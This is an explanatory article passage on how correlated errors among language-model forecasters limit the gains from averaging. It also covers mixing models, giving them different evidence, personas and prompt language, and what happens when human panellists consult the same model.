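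In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that a system from the company Cassi AI had become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench questions taken from prediction markets. The superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares constantly improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts.

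*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. Researchers still need to learn, it adds, how well they do on other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. Panels on AI ask many questions of these other kinds, including how much cybercrime will cost if AI progresses rapidly. The Metaculus questions also resolved within months, so the results are weak evidence of how well models forecast events in 2040.

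### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. They used published results from two leaderboards, Helm and Hugging Face, and estimated which characteristics of the models predicted agreement:

| | Helm | Hugging Face |
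|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 71 | 349 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 33% | 12.7% |
| Increase if both have the same developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | no data | 7.6 points |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

Accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies build them. This may be partly because strong models miss only the hardest questions, which often have one tempting wrong answer. Faulty questions can also produce agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong and found that the models sometimes agreed because the test was flawed.

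Shared mistakes limit how much a majority vote can improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on Colombian law and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

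In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. By the earlier formula, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro describes these three models as a single oracle with noise.

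That description is too strong, because Spiro's measure produces high correlations even between forecasters with separate evidence. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. In the earlier coin example, the errors of two forecasters who see separate flips have a correlation of 0.67. Spiro contrasts the models' 0.77 with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But human correlations also depend on the task, and they reached 0.90 for the football probabilities in Keck and Tang's control groups.

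All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of 11 points, so it would do little to correct this shared bias.

Nobody has established how much of the overlap comes from training data. Spiro suggests that the models learned from much of the same web text, but that similar architectures and similar training on human feedback could also explain the result. The study can't separate these causes.

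### Copies of one model and mixtures of several

Averaging repeated forecasts from the same model does help, because its answers vary from run to run. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten forecasts from GPT-5.1 lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. It also made the forecasts more coherent: the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and the squared error in that sum fell by 76%.

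If the variation between runs is random, even an unlimited number of runs would lower the Brier score only to about 0.141. Every copy shares the remaining error, and reducing it requires a different forecaster or different evidence.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the same research on 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and drew three forecasts per question from each. Four were standard models, and the fifth was an open OpenAI model with extra training on forecasting questions. The researchers then scored 101 combinations of five forecasts, with at most three from any one model.

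The best team used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where 50% on every question earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100, this is how much the score fell when they removed a model and chose the best team without it:

| Model removed | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | about 1.7 |
| Specially trained model | about 0.6 |
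| GPT-5 | less than 0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | less than 0.1 |

Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. The theory of averaging predicts the same pattern for human panels.

The gains are small, and some of them are probably luck, since Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same questions on which they scored it. The researchers, who work for the forecasting-system company Mantic, treat the ranking of the models as more reliable than the exact figures. Mixing models helped less in *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), where seven models forecast 104 football matches and their average forecast had a Brier score only 0.0047 better than a typical member's.

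Variety also doesn't make up for a large loss of accuracy. In the Metaculus summer tournament, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the −0.26 scored by a team of the top ten. The larger team included many more designs, but also many weaker forecasters. An organiser who recruits from more countries by accepting much less accurate members could get a similar result.

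### Giving models different evidence

Copies of one model can also disagree because they are given different documents. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) introduces InfoDelphi, a system that gives every copy the most relevant documents on a question and divides the rest among them. The copies then discuss the question. On one prediction-market question, copies given identical evidence all relied on the same misleading document, and their forecast had a Brier score of 0.46, the score for giving a 32% probability to an event that happened. Copies with different private documents corrected the mistake during discussion.

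InfoDelphi was more accurate than nine other methods, and the paper argues theoretically that dividing the evidence makes errors less correlated. This result is the most relevant to human panels because the panel members differed in information but not in identity. An organiser could copy the design by giving all members the same short briefing and asking each to research a different part of the question.

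Different search engines may return many of the same articles, so using a different one may not be enough to reduce shared error. Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different research set-ups, and none was clearly the most accurate. However, that comparison measured the bots' accuracy, not how correlated their errors were.

Giving everyone the same strong clue can improve each forecast while making the forecasts more alike. On ForecastBench's market questions, participants see a recent market price before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the benchmark's own models with and without that price. On an accuracy index where answering 50% every time scores 50, the typical score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

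Dominus also found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with market prices. The models didn't necessarily copy the prices, since good forecasters may reach similar answers independently. But averaging many forecasts that closely follow one price adds little information beyond the price itself.

### Personas and people

In *Prompting for Policy*, Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) gave GPT-4o 2,368 personas, which are descriptions that tell a model whom to answer as. All of them described people with expertise in euro-area monetary policy. The model answered 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters as each persona, and it also answered each round 100 times with no persona. Every prompt for a round included the same economic data and the bank's latest press release.

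Personas made no measurable difference to accuracy. The average gap in error was 0.01 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The forecasts also varied little across personas. For next-year inflation, their typical standard deviation was 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 among the human experts. By the diversity prediction theorem, a spread of 0.04 lowers the squared error of the mean by less than 0.002, which is negligible when the typical error is about one percentage point.

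Other studies have found that personas affect accuracy. Iadisernia and Camassa cite a study by Anne Hansen and colleagues that replicated the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that forecasts were less accurate without personas based on the real participants' education and employers. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025), practical roles such as a human-resources manager did better than more speculative ones, and prompts that combined two roles had lower average errors than prompts with one. A role can therefore change how a model approaches a question, much as Keck and Tang's instructions changed how people made judgments.

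None of these studies tests what a foreign panel member would add. A model told that it is an economist in Jakarta still has the same training as the other copies and no additional Indonesian business news. A real economist in Jakarta may have a different background and different information. The failure of personas in the European experiment is therefore evidence against relying on persona labels, but not against recruiting people from other countries.

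An experiment could separate the effect of a persona from the effect of local news. Researchers could give some copies of a model an Indonesian persona, some a collection of Indonesian news, some both and some neither, then compare their errors on questions about Indonesia. If the news reduced errors and the persona didn't, that would favour recruiting panellists for local knowledge. The experiment still wouldn't measure the effect of habits of thought that people acquire over a lifetime.

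### Models from different countries and languages

No one has yet measured well whether models built in different countries make less correlated forecasting errors. In the test by Aitchison and colleagues, Kimi K2.5, the only standard model from a Chinese company, and GPT-5 both gave forecasts close to those of Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4, an American model, was the outlier among the standard models. One Chinese model is too few to generalize from, but in this test nationality was a poor guide to which model would add something new.

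Prompting in another language can change a model's political positions. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that switching from English to Mandarin moved all 11 models towards pro-China positions, wherever their developers were based. Switching to Portuguese had about a seventh of the effect, so most of the shift was specific to Mandarin.

The effect is weaker on other tasks. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models to score countries' histories, first in English and then in a language tied to each country, such as Persian for Iran. The scores barely changed, and the models often wrote out their reasoning in English. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) had models simulate people's survey answers and found that Chinese prompts improved accuracy on some topics but not consistently.

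These studies measured opinions, historical scores and simulated survey answers rather than errors in forecasts. Asking a model a question in Swahili also doesn't give it Kenyan news that it lacks. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026), which tests forecasts of armed conflict in 22 countries, notes that the news index it uses and the models' training texts are mostly in English. Searching for sources in local languages varies the evidence more directly than translating the question does.

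### When panel members consult the same model

Panel members in Nairobi, Jakarta and Toronto may now all consult the same language model before they answer. Like discussion among members, this can make each of them more accurate but also make their errors more similar.

Take the same ten people as in the earlier discussion example, each with an expected squared error of 100 and errors that correlate at 0.2. A model has an expected squared error of 60, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. The table shows what happens when everybody moves their forecast towards the model's:

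| How far members move | Each member's expected squared error | Panel's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100 | 28 |
| Halfway | 40 | 22 |
| Three-quarters of the way | 40 | 35.5 |

Individuals benefit equally from moving halfway or three-quarters of the way towards the model's forecast, but the panel improves if they move halfway and gets worse if they move three-quarters, which no member could tell from their own score. The organiser could do better than either by collecting forecasts made without the model, then adding the model's forecast with a weight of about 32%, which would lower the panel's expected squared error to 19.

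The gain would be smaller if models share people's biases, and Spiro found signs that they do. Before ChatGPT came out, Metaculus forecasters and the models tended to overestimate the chance of "yes" on the same subjects. The correlation was 0.87, but it covered only five subjects and was only borderline significant.

Spiro also tested whether Metaculus forecasters had moved towards the models' answers, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. After allowing for movement towards the actual outcome, the community forecast moved about 0.2 points towards the models' for every ten points that originally separated them. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.7 points, and the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

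The second set of forecasts was made soon after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old. The models in the comparison were released later, so those forecasters could not have used them. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the result about how much panel members rely on models in late 2026.

Asking members to use different models would help only partly, because the strongest ones often make the same mistakes. An organiser could measure the problem by recording each member's forecast before and after they consult a model, along with the model's name and its answer. If errors in forecasts from Nairobi and Toronto are more correlated after members consult models than before, the consultation has removed some of the diversity the organiser recruited.
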